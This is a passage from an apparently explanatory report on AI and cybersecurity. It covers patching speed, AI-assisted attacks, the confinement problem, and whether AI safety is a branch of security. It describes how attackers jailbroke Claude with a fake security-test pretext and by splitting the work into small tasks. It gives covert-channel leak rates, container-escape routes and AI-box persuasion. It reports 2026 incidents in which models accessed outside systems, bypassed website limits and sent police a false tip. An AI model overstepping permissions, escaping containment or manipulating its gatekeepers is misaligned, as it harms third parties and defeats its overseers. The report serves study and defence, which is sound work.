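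The period after a patch is therefore often the most dangerous for those who have not installed it. In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows file sharing. Two months later, a malicious program called WannaCry used the flaw to lock computers around the world and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The NSA had known about the flaw and had developed an exploit for its own use, which someone then stole and published. Soghoian asks whether the agency also knew about the cryptographic weaknesses before the AI companies found them, a question only people with access to classified information can answer.

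Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, found that the average time attackers took to exploit a newly disclosed flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five in 2023. Language models could not yet write many useful exploits in 2023, so they can't have caused most of the fall, but they can shorten the time further.

Suppose a million computers need a patch, and half of those still unpatched install it every 30 days. If attackers need 30 days to write an exploit, 500,000 computers are exposed when the attacks start. If AI lets them write the exploit in one day, about 977,000 are exposed. If half of the unpatched computers instead install the patch every five days, about 870,000 are exposed after one day, but fewer than 16,000 after 30 days. Faster patching therefore leaves attackers much less time, though it does not stop the first attacks.

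Firefox updates itself, so most of its users receive a fix within days. A hospital may have to ask a manufacturer to approve an update for a scanner, and a factory may be able to stop its machines only twice a year. Some cheap cameras and routers never receive updates at all. According to Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, organisations completely fixed only about 54% of a group of exploited flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, taking a median of 32 days. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre predicted in May 2025 that AI would widen the divide between organisations that can keep up and a large number that can't.

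### The outages of November 2026

Installing patches faster has its own dangers, and a series of outages in November 2026 drew attention to them. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes the outages. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had trouble with payments on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the NSA all had outages the next day.

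The US government and the companies maintained that there was no evidence linking the outages to each other or to a cyberattack. Hackers did break into an unclassified CIA system in a separate incident. Microsoft traced its failure partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI had not caused it.

The connection with AI is clearest at the NSA. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, and the authorities had urged everyone to update. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said this patching had stopped some systems from restarting properly, including some at the NSA. The agency mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance. In the same week, the authorities told organisations to patch the programming language Java, where a security startup had found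 a flaw with AI's help.

One official's explanation of one outage is weak evidence that AI-driven patching causes widespread failures, but it does show why careful organisations test patches before installing them, and why simply telling them to hurry is poor advice. The move to post-quantum cryptography has the same problem on a larger scale. Soghoian fears a rushed change to the whole internet, without the years of planning and testing that went into repairing software that stored years as two digits before the year 2000.

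### AI in real attacks

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company had discovered in September that a group it believed worked for the Chinese state was using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers told Claude that it was doing a legitimate test for a security firm, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude explored the targets' networks, found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data.

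Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. The attackers succeeded in only a small number of cases. They mostly used ordinary security tools, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had released almost no technical details that others could check. Anthropic had the best evidence because it could see the attackers' conversations with Claude, but it also sells Claude and so had an interest in how the public saw the incident.

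Amazon's security team described a less sophisticated campaign in February 2026. A Russian-speaking criminal or small group with limited skills had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The attackers looked for firewalls whose login pages were open to the internet and tried weak passwords. Amazon saw no sign that they had exploited any flaw in the firewalls themselves. They usually moved on when a network was better protected. AI let them attack many more targets, but a second login step, such as a code from a phone, would have stopped much of the campaign.

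The break-in at Anthropic by Cathedral's AI agents in October 2026 suggests that well-funded companies are vulnerable too, at least through other companies' software.

The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete without help was doubling about every eight months. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against a company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies best to small, poorly protected organisations, which are also the ones that patch slowly.

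Official assessments agree that attackers are using AI, but not on whether it helps attackers or defenders more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which independent experts wrote with the backing of some 30 governments, called the balance uncertain. In December the NSA and its partner agencies said it was inevitable that advanced AI would be widely used, including by criminals and foreign adversaries.

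### Where the advantage lies

Defenders have several advantages that a model of flaws and probabilities leaves out. They have the source code, while attackers often have only the finished program. Defenders can search the code for flaws before release, and a single fix protects everyone who installs it. They have also had earlier access to the strongest models, through Project Glasswing and the companies' private reports to the US government on cryptography. Anthropic argues that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, but this is true only if they can act before someone else has a comparable model.

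Attackers gain more than defenders from AI that is fast but unreliable, because they can usually try another exploit when one fails. A defender can't experiment this way with patches in a hospital, where a bad one could stop the machines, and even the best systems in DARPA's 2025 contest produced a fair number of wrong patches. Attackers also avoid delays that can hold up defenders, such as waiting for a volunteer to read 372 reports or for a manufacturer to approve an update.

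For the next few years, AI probably favours attackers who target old devices, small organisations and software that nobody is paid to maintain. It may already favour defenders of a product like Firefox, whose developers can search all of the code, repair it and update nearly every copy within days. The same AI model can help one defender and harm another, depending mostly on how long each takes to install a fix, whereas the agenda treated the balance as a property of the technology.

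## Can a highly capable AI system be contained?

A container has to let a program run but stop it from affecting anything outside, except through channels that the operators have chosen. The program is already inside the computer system, whereas most attackers start outside and try to get in. Computer scientists took up this problem in the early 1970s, when a program could do only what its author had written into it.

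A container can be very strong if the program inside does almost nothing. Current AI systems are useful because they read web pages, run code and talk to people, and each of these gives them a way to affect the world.

### The confinement problem

A company may run somebody else's tax program on its confidential accounts. It can stop the program from opening other files, but the program's owner may have written it to pass the accounts on. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) named the task of preventing such leaks. He pointed out that a leak usually leaves no evidence, unlike a mistake, which shows up in the program's results.

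Butler Lampson, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, collected examples of possible leaks and sorted them into three kinds:

- Storage. The program writes the data to a file that its owner can read, or remembers the data until the owner next uses the program. Even permission to read a file can be enough. If the system stops two programs from opening the same file at once, one program can signal to another by opening and closing it.
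- Legitimate channels. The owner has to receive a bill, and the program can hide data in the amount.
- Covert channels, which nobody meant to carry information. The program alternates between heavy and light computing, and another program on the same machine notices its own speed changing.

Forbidding the program to call others would close these paths, but Lampson considered that impractical because almost every program needs the operating system. The customer therefore has to trust the operating system, and every other program that the confined one calls must be either trusted or confined too. Lampson suggested that the customer work out the bill in advance from published prices. To counter covert channels, the operating system could slow the program down or add meaningless disk activity, so that the machine's load follows a pattern the customer has chosen.

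Lampson conceded that this might take a lot of resources, and that there was probably no rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system. A less demanding option was to accept some leakage and limit its speed.

### How much a slow channel leaks in a day

Lampson gave no speeds, but a program that sent one bit per second, computing hard for a one and idling for a zero, would leak 86,400 bits a day if the receiver read every signal correctly. That is 10,800 bytes, about as much as a 1,800-word letter.

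Other programs also affect the machine's speed, so the receiver will misread some signals. If it misreads a share *p* of them, information theory gives the most that each signal can carry, in bits:

*C* = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

| Signals misread | Bits leaked per day | Time to leak a 256-bit key | Time to leak a terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86,400 | About 4 minutes | About 250,000 years |
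| 10% | About 45,900 | About 8 minutes | About 480,000 years |
| 45% | About 620 | About 10 hours | About 35 million years |

A receiver that misreads 45% of the signals does only slightly better than chance, but the key still leaks within a day. Lampson noted that a suitable code can get a message through no matter how small the effect on the machine is, as long as it is not zero.

A channel like this is far too slow for stealing the weights of a large model but fast enough for stealing a key. Operators who can't close it can slow it down. At one signal every 1,000 seconds, it leaks about 86 bits a day. If the operators also replace their 256-bit keys daily, an eavesdropper never gets more than about a third of one, which leaves about 2¹⁷⁰ possibilities to try. Even on seL4, designers have to close or slow timing channels themselves, because the kernel's proofs don't cover them.

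### When the program can search for a way out

The tax program can use only the channels its author knew about, but a capable AI system can look for others while it runs, including some nobody has thought of. Containers also consist largely of ordinary software, such as virtual machines and drivers, and AI models have become very good at finding flaws in such software.

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) describes how a system might break out without any hostile goal. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.) In its example, researchers train a system to get the highest possible score in Super Mario Brothers. Human players have found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game, which is enough to set the score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest signed 32-bit integer. But the software around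 the game may allow larger scores. By breaking into that software too, the system could get a higher score, and it would then be running its own code on a server. From there it might discover the internet and many other games of Mario whose scores could be higher.

Operators can first have another AI model search the container for flaws, which is roughly how Russell and colleagues envisioned automated exploit-checkers. But the checking model will often be older than the one they want to test. If the older model has a 90% chance of finding each of a container's 20 flaws, and the newer model has a 50% chance of finding each flaw that remains, the newer model has about a 64% chance of finding at least one.

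An AI system that can hold a conversation can also try to influence its operator. Lampson's rules require the customer to trust anything the program calls that nobody can confine, by which he meant the operating system. The operator is in the same position, because he or she can leave work and contact other people. Containment can therefore be no more reliable than the operator's judgement.

### Systems that only answer questions

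Roman Yampolskiy applied Lampson's problem to AI in *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), the article the agenda cites on containers. One safeguard he considered was letting the system answer only yes or no. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues quote his view that an AI should never leave the box "regardless of circumstances".

Yes-or-no answers limit a legitimate channel to one bit per question. After 20 questions, the system has been able to choose among about a million possible sequences of answers, which doesn't leave much room for a clever argument or a hidden program, or for anything useful. A 1,000-word report takes up about 48,000 bits in an ordinary text file. The operators could extract it with 48,000 questions, but that many answers could also carry a harmful message of the same length.

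Containment is easier if a simple program can check the system's answer. For example, a container could pass a mathematical proof to a proof checker and let out only the verdict. If the checker accepted the proof, the operators would learn that the theorem is true, unless the system had exploited a flaw in the checker. They would not learn why the theorem is true, which is often what mathematicians most want to know.

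Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a looser arrangement in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). Their "Oracle AI" can take open-ended questions, but its only action in the world is to answer them. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI system but could still be dangerous. One reason is that people act on the answers. If an oracle explains how to make a new drug, chemists will make it and patients will take it, and neither group may be able to foresee all of the drug's effects.

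### What the AI-box games can show

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, began playing a game with people who were sure they would never let an AI system out of its box. He played the AI and the other person played the gatekeeper. They exchanged typed messages for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper could win just by refusing until the end. Some gatekeepers let him out even though it cost them money. Yudkowsky reported in a 2008 essay that he had won three of five games, and Babcock and colleagues report that other people have since repeated the result.

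Yudkowsky's wins show that a person who has firmly decided to refuse can still be persuaded. He had only human abilities, and a more capable AI system might do better.

The games cannot show how often a real gatekeeper would give in. Three wins in five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 15% and 95% even if the five players had been a random sample, and they were volunteers. Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so nobody can tell which arguments worked or whether they depended on the game. Players know that nothing will really escape, which probably makes it easier to give in, but they also know that the AI's promises are fictional, whereas a real system might be able to offer a treatment for the gatekeeper's sick child.

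The game also lets one person alone decide whether to release the AI. Requiring two people to agree, as the survey suggested for critical decisions, would make persuasion harder, though not twice as hard if both people read the same convincing message.

### A container for testing

János Kramár, who had contributed heavily to the first draft of the 2015 agenda, worked with James Babcock and Yampolskiy on the narrower problem of containing an AI system while it is being tested. Researchers have to test a new system to find out whether it is dangerous, but if it is, the tests may be dangerous too. A system that recognises a test might try to pass it by any means, including taking control of the computer that runs it. Since nobody knows in advance how capable the system is, the container has to withstand one much more capable than expected.

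They set out six requirements for such a container:

- It blocks unintended channels. These include the internet, but also radio interference from the hardware and deleted files that are still on the disk.
- It protects logs and debugging information. A programmer who inspects the system should see what it is really computing, not something it has produced for the programmer to see.
- It has reliable tripwires, which the system can neither remove nor examine in detail.
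- It makes every test repeatable, so that researchers can rerun a suspicious one with more instruments attached.
- It can restore the hardware to a clean state after each test. The system must never be able to rewrite firmware, the software built into hardware components.
- It keeps tests separate, so that two experiments on the same hardware can't exchange information.

Lampson's note required a confined program to forget everything between uses, which is something like the clean state. Protected logs and repeatable tests are new. The company with the tax program only wants its taxes calculated, but researchers run a system in this container to learn about it. A system that could alter the records would spoil the experiment even if it never escaped.

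Disconnecting the computer from all networks is therefore not enough, because it does not secure the logs or the firmware, and developers may reconnect the machine when the restriction hinders their work. In 2016 no available software met all six requirements. Researchers were still finding ways to escape the leading virtual machines, and those virtual machines also worked badly with graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs. Even a program written in a memory-safe language could sometimes corrupt memory by causing faults in the hardware.

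Babcock and colleagues nevertheless thought that a combination of existing methods could do much to contain an AI system. They recommended several layers, with alarms in the outer ones. A system that broke through the first layer would still have to get through the next without setting off an alarm, and the operators would have a chance to switch it off. They also proposed putting a security researcher in the AI system's position to see what the researcher could do. DARPA's red team did much the same when it attacked the HACMS quadcopter from its Linux part.

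### Isolation against usefulness

Lampson promised only that a confined program could not leak data. He did not promise that it would still work. For a tax program this may not matter much, but developers train AI systems to do as many different things as possible, and each restriction removes some of them:

| What the container lets out | What the system can still do | How it could still cause harm |
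|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing useful | Through channels the operators have missed |
| A proof checker's verdict | Establish that a theorem is true | Through a flaw in the checker |
| Yes-or-no answers | Advise on questions people have thought of | By giving bad advice |
| Free text | Explain, persuade and write programs | Through people who believe the text or run the programs |
| Actions on live websites | Do much of an office worker's job | Directly |

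Babcock and colleagues called a containment method light if it is about as much trouble for developers as using a software library, such as keeping an off switch within reach. A medium method noticeably slows developers down, and a heavy one, such as restricting the system to multiple-choice answers, severely limits what they can do with it. In 2016 they thought that developers would probably adopt only light methods, and that these would probably not be enough for AI systems that had shown they could improve themselves.

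Russell and colleagues suggested developing a system and its container together, which could ease this conflict. For example, a system built only to prove theorems needs no network connection, no memory of earlier tasks and no output except proofs in a formal language. Its designers could leave out everything else, so the container would have very little to check. The HACMS engineers applied this principle to the helicopter. They knew which messages each part had to send, so they could block all the others.

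Designing a container around a particular AI system suits narrow systems much better than the general assistants companies sell. A general assistant has no fixed list of messages it needs to send. Its developers discover many of its strengths and weaknesses only by testing it after training, so they can't design the container around them beforehand. Each new round of training can also change what the assistant can do without changing the container.

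### A proof that perfect containment is impossible

Alfonseca and colleagues argued that containment is mathematically impossible in the general case. Their proof rests on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this correctly for every program. If there were one, somebody could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

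The proof about harm goes as follows:

1. Assume that there is a procedure Harm(*R*, *D*). For any program *R* and any input *D*, it finishes in a finite time and determines correctly whether running *R* on *D* will harm people.
2. Choose any program *T* and any input *I*. *T* only computes and has no contact with the outside world, so it cannot harm anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program called HaltHarm. It runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* ever stops, does something that is certain to harm people.
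4. HaltHarm therefore harms people if *T* stops, and only if *T* stops.
5. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. If the answer is "harmful", *T* stops. If the answer is "harmless", *T* runs for ever.
6. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every program and every input. Turing proved that this is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues define a container as a procedure that determines whether a program will harm people, blocks it if so, and otherwise lets it run. They assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program and could take at least one harmful action. Under these assumptions, no container can make the right decision in every case.

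The proof strictly applies only to ideal computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, and if it returns to an earlier state without new input, it will repeat the same steps forever. In principle, another computer could therefore always work out whether it will stop. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so this method is of no practical use.

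### Refusing whatever the container cannot approve

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) objected that the proof concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers work with particular ones. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, which anyone can predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER also suggested that developers could build AI systems that don't run arbitrary programs, which would remove one of the proof's assumptions.

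Yampolskiy doubts that people can control advanced AI at all. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he noted the same restriction to arbitrary programs but still thought containment unlikely to succeed, and he quoted a claim that most researchers agree.

A container can also avoid the difficulty, even for arbitrary programs, by running only those it can prove harmless and refusing the rest, including those it cannot decide about. Under the theorem, such a container must refuse some harmless programs, but it need never run a harmful one. Alfonseca and colleagues are right that a practical container would have to accept a small rate of error, but every one of those errors can be an unnecessary refusal.

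A program might search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and harm people if it finds one. For more than 150 years nobody knew whether the search would succeed, so a cautious container would have had to block the program. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof that he had produced with an unreleased version of Claude (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The search will therefore never find a counterexample, and a container given the proof could let the program run.

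Many containers work without predicting what the program inside will do. For example, seL4 can give the camera program on a drone no capability to access the motors, so the harmful action in step 3 of the proof isn't available. This works well where the operators can list the harmful actions, but badly for an oracle, because its useful and harmful answers are all text.

Containing advanced AI is therefore hard for reasons other than Turing's result. A container that requires proof of harmlessness needs a precise definition of harm, which nobody can write, just as nobody can describe a stop sign by its pixel values. Nor can anyone yet prove much about what a model with billions of weights will do. Such a container would block almost everything the model produced. CSER accepted that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice, even though no theorem implies that they must be.

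### Containment at AI companies in 2026

In the early literature, an AI system has to break out of containment or persuade someone to release it, but in the incidents that Anthropic made public in 2026, the way out was already mostly open.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests from the same outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the open internet.

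One of the four cases dated from January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The company had first searched about 141,000 records of test runs, but missed a set that should have been included. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic judged the models' actions to be misaligned but narrow in scope. The models kept trying to solve the exercise, sometimes tried to stop the task, and never hid what they had done, so they were not trying to escape in the sense Yampolskiy or Yudkowsky had in mind. But a belief that they were in a simulation doesn't fully explain their behaviour, because Claude Mythos 5 still attacked when researchers edited one record to make it clearer that the situation was real.

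Anthropic's container software seems to have been more reliable than the way people configured it. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the end of August, describes a review of recent tests on unreleased models. In tests that used the company's own container software, the reviewers found no case of a model breaking out to reach something it was not supposed to. They did find that models had used several configuration mistakes, though none of these led to a break-in elsewhere. The review relied on automated monitors, so it could have missed a subtle escape.

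Anthropic also installed the kind of tripwire that the survey and Babcock's group had called for. A classifier checks for aggressive attempts to probe or leave the test environment, and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported a different set of problems. Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites, run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considered the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the four earlier cases. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

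Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that on 18 July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One of the pages concerned an unsolved homicide, and the model used a web form to send the Philadelphia police a false tip. It didn't have to break out of a container to do this, because Anthropic had given it access to live websites and a web form is a legitimate channel, like the bill in Lampson's example. A container could have prevented the tip only by blocking forms or by recognising which ones a model should leave alone.

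Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, adds that the measure covers all such evaluations and will last until the company is confident that it can control its agents. Anthropic also acknowledged that its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as searching the web and using a computer.

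Cutting the connection is a sensible precaution, but it has the drawback one would expect from the containment literature. Customers want agents that work on live websites, and tests on copies of websites will miss some of what those agents do on the real ones. Some of the behaviour that Anthropic disclosed in October was discovered only because the models could act on real websites.

In November Mills reported for Axios that advances in reasoning had made unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control" in internal tests. She had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. One researcher told her that models smarter than people could trick them, and that many existing safety methods would then stop working.

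With so many sources, the worry is probably widespread among staff, but their accounts are weaker evidence about whether containers work. None of the sources is named, and the article does not describe a test in which a model broke through a working barrier. The article also treats containing and controlling a model as one problem, although a model can disobey its instructions without leaving its container. It doesn't contradict Anthropic's August review, because the sources may have been talking about newer models.

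According to Mills, people at both companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would stop criminals from using the models but would not contain them well, because employees who want an unreleased model's help with research have to show it their code, read its answers and run the programs it writes. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security.

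## Is AI safety a branch of cybersecurity?

Anyone who builds a container for an AI system has to treat the system much as security engineers treat an untrusted program. This raises the question of whether AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from doing harm, is simply a part of cybersecurity. People who link the two fields make at least three different claims:

- AI safety is part of cybersecurity.
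- AI safety needs the same habits of thought as cybersecurity.
- AI safety can borrow some of cybersecurity's tools.

### Who claims what

The plainest statement that AI safety belongs to security is in a short blog post, *AI Security Has Serious Terminology Issues* (Thacker, 2023). Thacker used "AI Security" as the overarching term. He included under it AI alignment, which he defined as "Prevent AI from killing us", and AI safety, which he limited to stopping AI from saying harmful things. He wanted to help people find the right job adverts and online communities, and he did not argue that alignment and safety work is itself security work.

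The researcher Paul Christiano argued something like that in a 2016 essay, "Security and AI alignment". Alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* quotes him as writing that "if something is an alignment problem then it's a security problem", and the reverse. On this view neither field is a branch of the other, because they deal with the same problems. Christiano's reasons were that an AI system's code, hardware and rewards have to withstand adversaries anyway, and that any serious failure that could arise naturally in advanced AI will probably first be engineered by an attacker.

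The prediction about attackers may not always hold. For example, an AI system might behave well until it reads a message signed with its developer's secret key. Attackers couldn't forge the signature, so they couldn't expose the failure to everyone else by triggering it early.

The claim about habits of thought comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who played the AI-box games, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* compares the difficulty of designing a smarter-than-human AI that doesn't become an adversary to that of cryptography. It advises AI designers to submit their schemes to outside scrutiny, as cryptographers do, because anyone can invent a code they can't break themselves.

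Hardly anyone disputes that some cybersecurity tools carry over to AI safety. *Parallels* lists red teams, fuzzing, formal verification and the principle of least privilege, which means giving each program only the access it needs. It also mentions that Ian Goodfellow, who helped to explain adversarial examples, reportedly expected that people who could solve the security problems would also be able to solve alignment.

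### A list of failures without hackers

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, compared the two fields using a list of AI failures. (The second author, supposedly of Microsoft, seems to be a joking credit to Yampolskiy's spellchecking software.) The list has 16 entries from 1959 to 2016, ten of them from the last two years. The failures include a factory robot that killed a man, image-tagging software that classified black people as gorillas, and a Go program of world-champion strength that lost a game. The paper describes the trend as exponential, but such a list would also grow if people used more AI and journalists wrote about it more often.

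Yampolskiy deliberately left out failures caused by hacking, so the list shows that AI systems often go wrong, not that their failures resemble attacks. One entry, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which became abusive on Twitter in 2016, is hard to classify. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses Tay to illustrate a grey area, because ordinary users sometimes feed a system hostile input out of curiosity or for fun.

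The paper's main argument for a close tie between AI safety and cybersecurity is that education, law and religion have not stopped people from lying and stealing, and that an AI system of human-level intelligence would be just as hard to make safe. Yampolskiy therefore considers AI safety "at least partially" an adversarial field, a much weaker claim than Thacker's.

Yampolskiy also pointed out that cybersecurity tries to reduce the number of successful attacks, whereas safeguards on a superintelligent system have to stop all of them, because a single failure might be irreversible. A bank, by contrast, can absorb an occasional loss. A safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts has only about a 37% chance of stopping all of 1,000 independent attempts. Yampolskiy also holds that every security system eventually fails, and he accepts that no permanent, completely safe option therefore exists for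 superintelligence. He thinks people could get most of the benefits from AI built for particular tasks.

### Security mindset

The security expert Bruce Schneier and a friend once opened an ant farm and found a card for ordering the ants by mail. The friend was surprised that anyone could get ants that way. Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anybody he named. He calls this the security mindset. Engineers normally think about how to make something work, while security engineers think about how someone could make it fail.

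MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky, quotes this story and then divides the mindset into two skills. One, "ordinary paranoia", is imagining an attack and blocking it. A programmer who fears that someone will steal a password file might encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere. But the computer still has to be able to decrypt the passwords, and an attacker might find a way to make it do so.

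The deeper skill is to design a system that doesn't rely on the attacker being unable to read the file. The computer can store only a hash of each password, which is the output of a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. When a user types a password, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the file gets only hashes, which the login page won't accept as passwords.

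Adding more hidden keys would help much less, because somebody who can read the disk can probably find seven keys as easily as two. Developers increasingly protect AI systems with several alignment techniques at once, because no single technique is reliable. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether these techniques share weaknesses. If three techniques each fail 10% of the time, all three fail at once 0.1% of the time if their failures are independent, but up to 10% if the same condition defeats them all.

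Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to an AI system that might improve itself overnight. He would prefer a system that measures its own improvement and, beyond a certain limit, stops until a person approves. Its developers then don't have to rely on a guess that it won't improve dangerously fast, or watch it all night. They still have to trust the measurement, but Yudkowsky considers that a better problem to have.

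### Why average performance can mislead

The dialogue gives a numerical argument for this caution. A program that accepts 1,000 bytes of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. At a billion random inputs a second, the first misbehaviour would take about 10²²⁹¹ seconds to appear on average, so it will never happen by accident. Someone who understands the program might still find such an input quite quickly.

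Yudkowsky adds that the attacker's search matters more than the attacker's hostility. Any process that strongly selects for one result can reach cases that the designer never considered.

Suppose an AI system generates *n* random plans and carries out the one with the highest score. The designers forgot something when they defined the score, so one plan in a million does serious harm and yet scores higher than every acceptable plan. The chance that the system chooses a harmful plan is

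1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

| Plans considered | Chance of a harmful choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

The designers might test the system with 1,000 plans per decision, see harm once in a thousand decisions, and expect to fix the occasional problem. A more capable version with the same score would do harm almost every time, even though nobody has attacked it. Yampolskiy mentions harmless real cases of bad scores, including a program that paused a game to avoid losing and one that rode a bicycle in circles around its target.

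This calculation depends on the harmful plans scoring higher than the good ones. If their scores were no better than average, a longer search would leave the risk at one in a million. The calculation also depends on the system searching for the highest score, and some researchers doubt that trained models do this.

### Pope's objections

Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, argued that intuitions from computer security are a poor guide to machine learning. Cryptographic systems are fragile. For example, programmers add random text called a salt to each password before hashing it, and the salt would be nearly useless if they added it after hashing. But a language model usually works almost as well if someone swaps two neighbouring layers. Researchers can also train copies of a model on different tasks and add the changes together to get one model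 that does all the tasks well.

This is good evidence that machine learning tolerates imperfect conditions, but not that models withstand someone deliberately searching for their weaknesses. Networks that cope well with random noise are still fooled by adversarial examples.

Quintin Pope's more important argument is that training, unlike an attacker, doesn't adapt to get around safety measures. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers find ways around it. But if a technique produces an AI with good values 99% of the time, using it once won't make it less likely to work the next time, so Pope considers such a technique close to a full solution.

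How close AI safety is to cybersecurity depends on what happens in the other 1% of cases. If developers used the technique on 100 models, and each had an independent 1% chance of turning out badly, the chance of at least one bad model would be 63%. That might be acceptable for chatbots, but not for systems whose first serious failure could be impossible to recover from.

Pope accepts that users attack models, but notes that ChatGPT does not try to jailbreak itself. He also argues that values can be good without surviving every possible input. Torture or starvation could make almost anyone act badly, but we don't conclude that everyone is immoral. He thinks it matters more whether a person or an AI system tries to avoid such situations.

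Pope also points out that security researchers usually know when they have broken something, because they have either obtained the secret key or they haven't. Alignment researchers often disagree about what a failure means. Some consider jailbreaks proof that a training method doesn't work, but Pope does not. This limits how much AI researchers can learn by breaking things the way the security profession does.

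Pope concedes that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an intelligent adversary, but he thinks developers should avoid creating one rather than try to build defences that would hold against it. Yudkowsky gives much the same advice in his dialogue, and *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* quotes a related rule from *AI safety mindset*, "Niceness as the first line of defense". Defenders in ordinary cybersecurity rarely have this option, since a bank can't choose to have no thieves. Pope and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how hard it is to train an AI that isn't hostile, and experience with computer security can't settle that.

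### Optimisation without an enemy

Training can exploit a weakness even if neither the model nor any person intends it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR AI, explains how. Developers often use a second model to help train the main one. For example, a reward model learns from people's ratings to predict how much they would like an answer, and the developers then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. If the reward model overrates some bad answers, training will push the main model towards them.

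This is the mistaken score from the calculation above, with training as the search process. FAR AI notes that the adversary might be "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps). Pope is right that SGD doesn't plot against anyone, but the reward model still has to withstand it.

FAR AI's risk ratings, which it describes as subjective, are high for training with a learned reward. They are low to medium for training a model to imitate examples, because an imitator has little incentive to exploit a helper model. Security habits are therefore most useful when developers optimise hard against a measure that might be wrong.

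If a model had hostile tendencies, making it more capable would strengthen those along with the useful ones. A discussion of *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* concludes that if tools for inspecting a model's reasoning detect only some kinds of bad reasoning, a capable adversary will use the other kinds.

### Accidents and attacks

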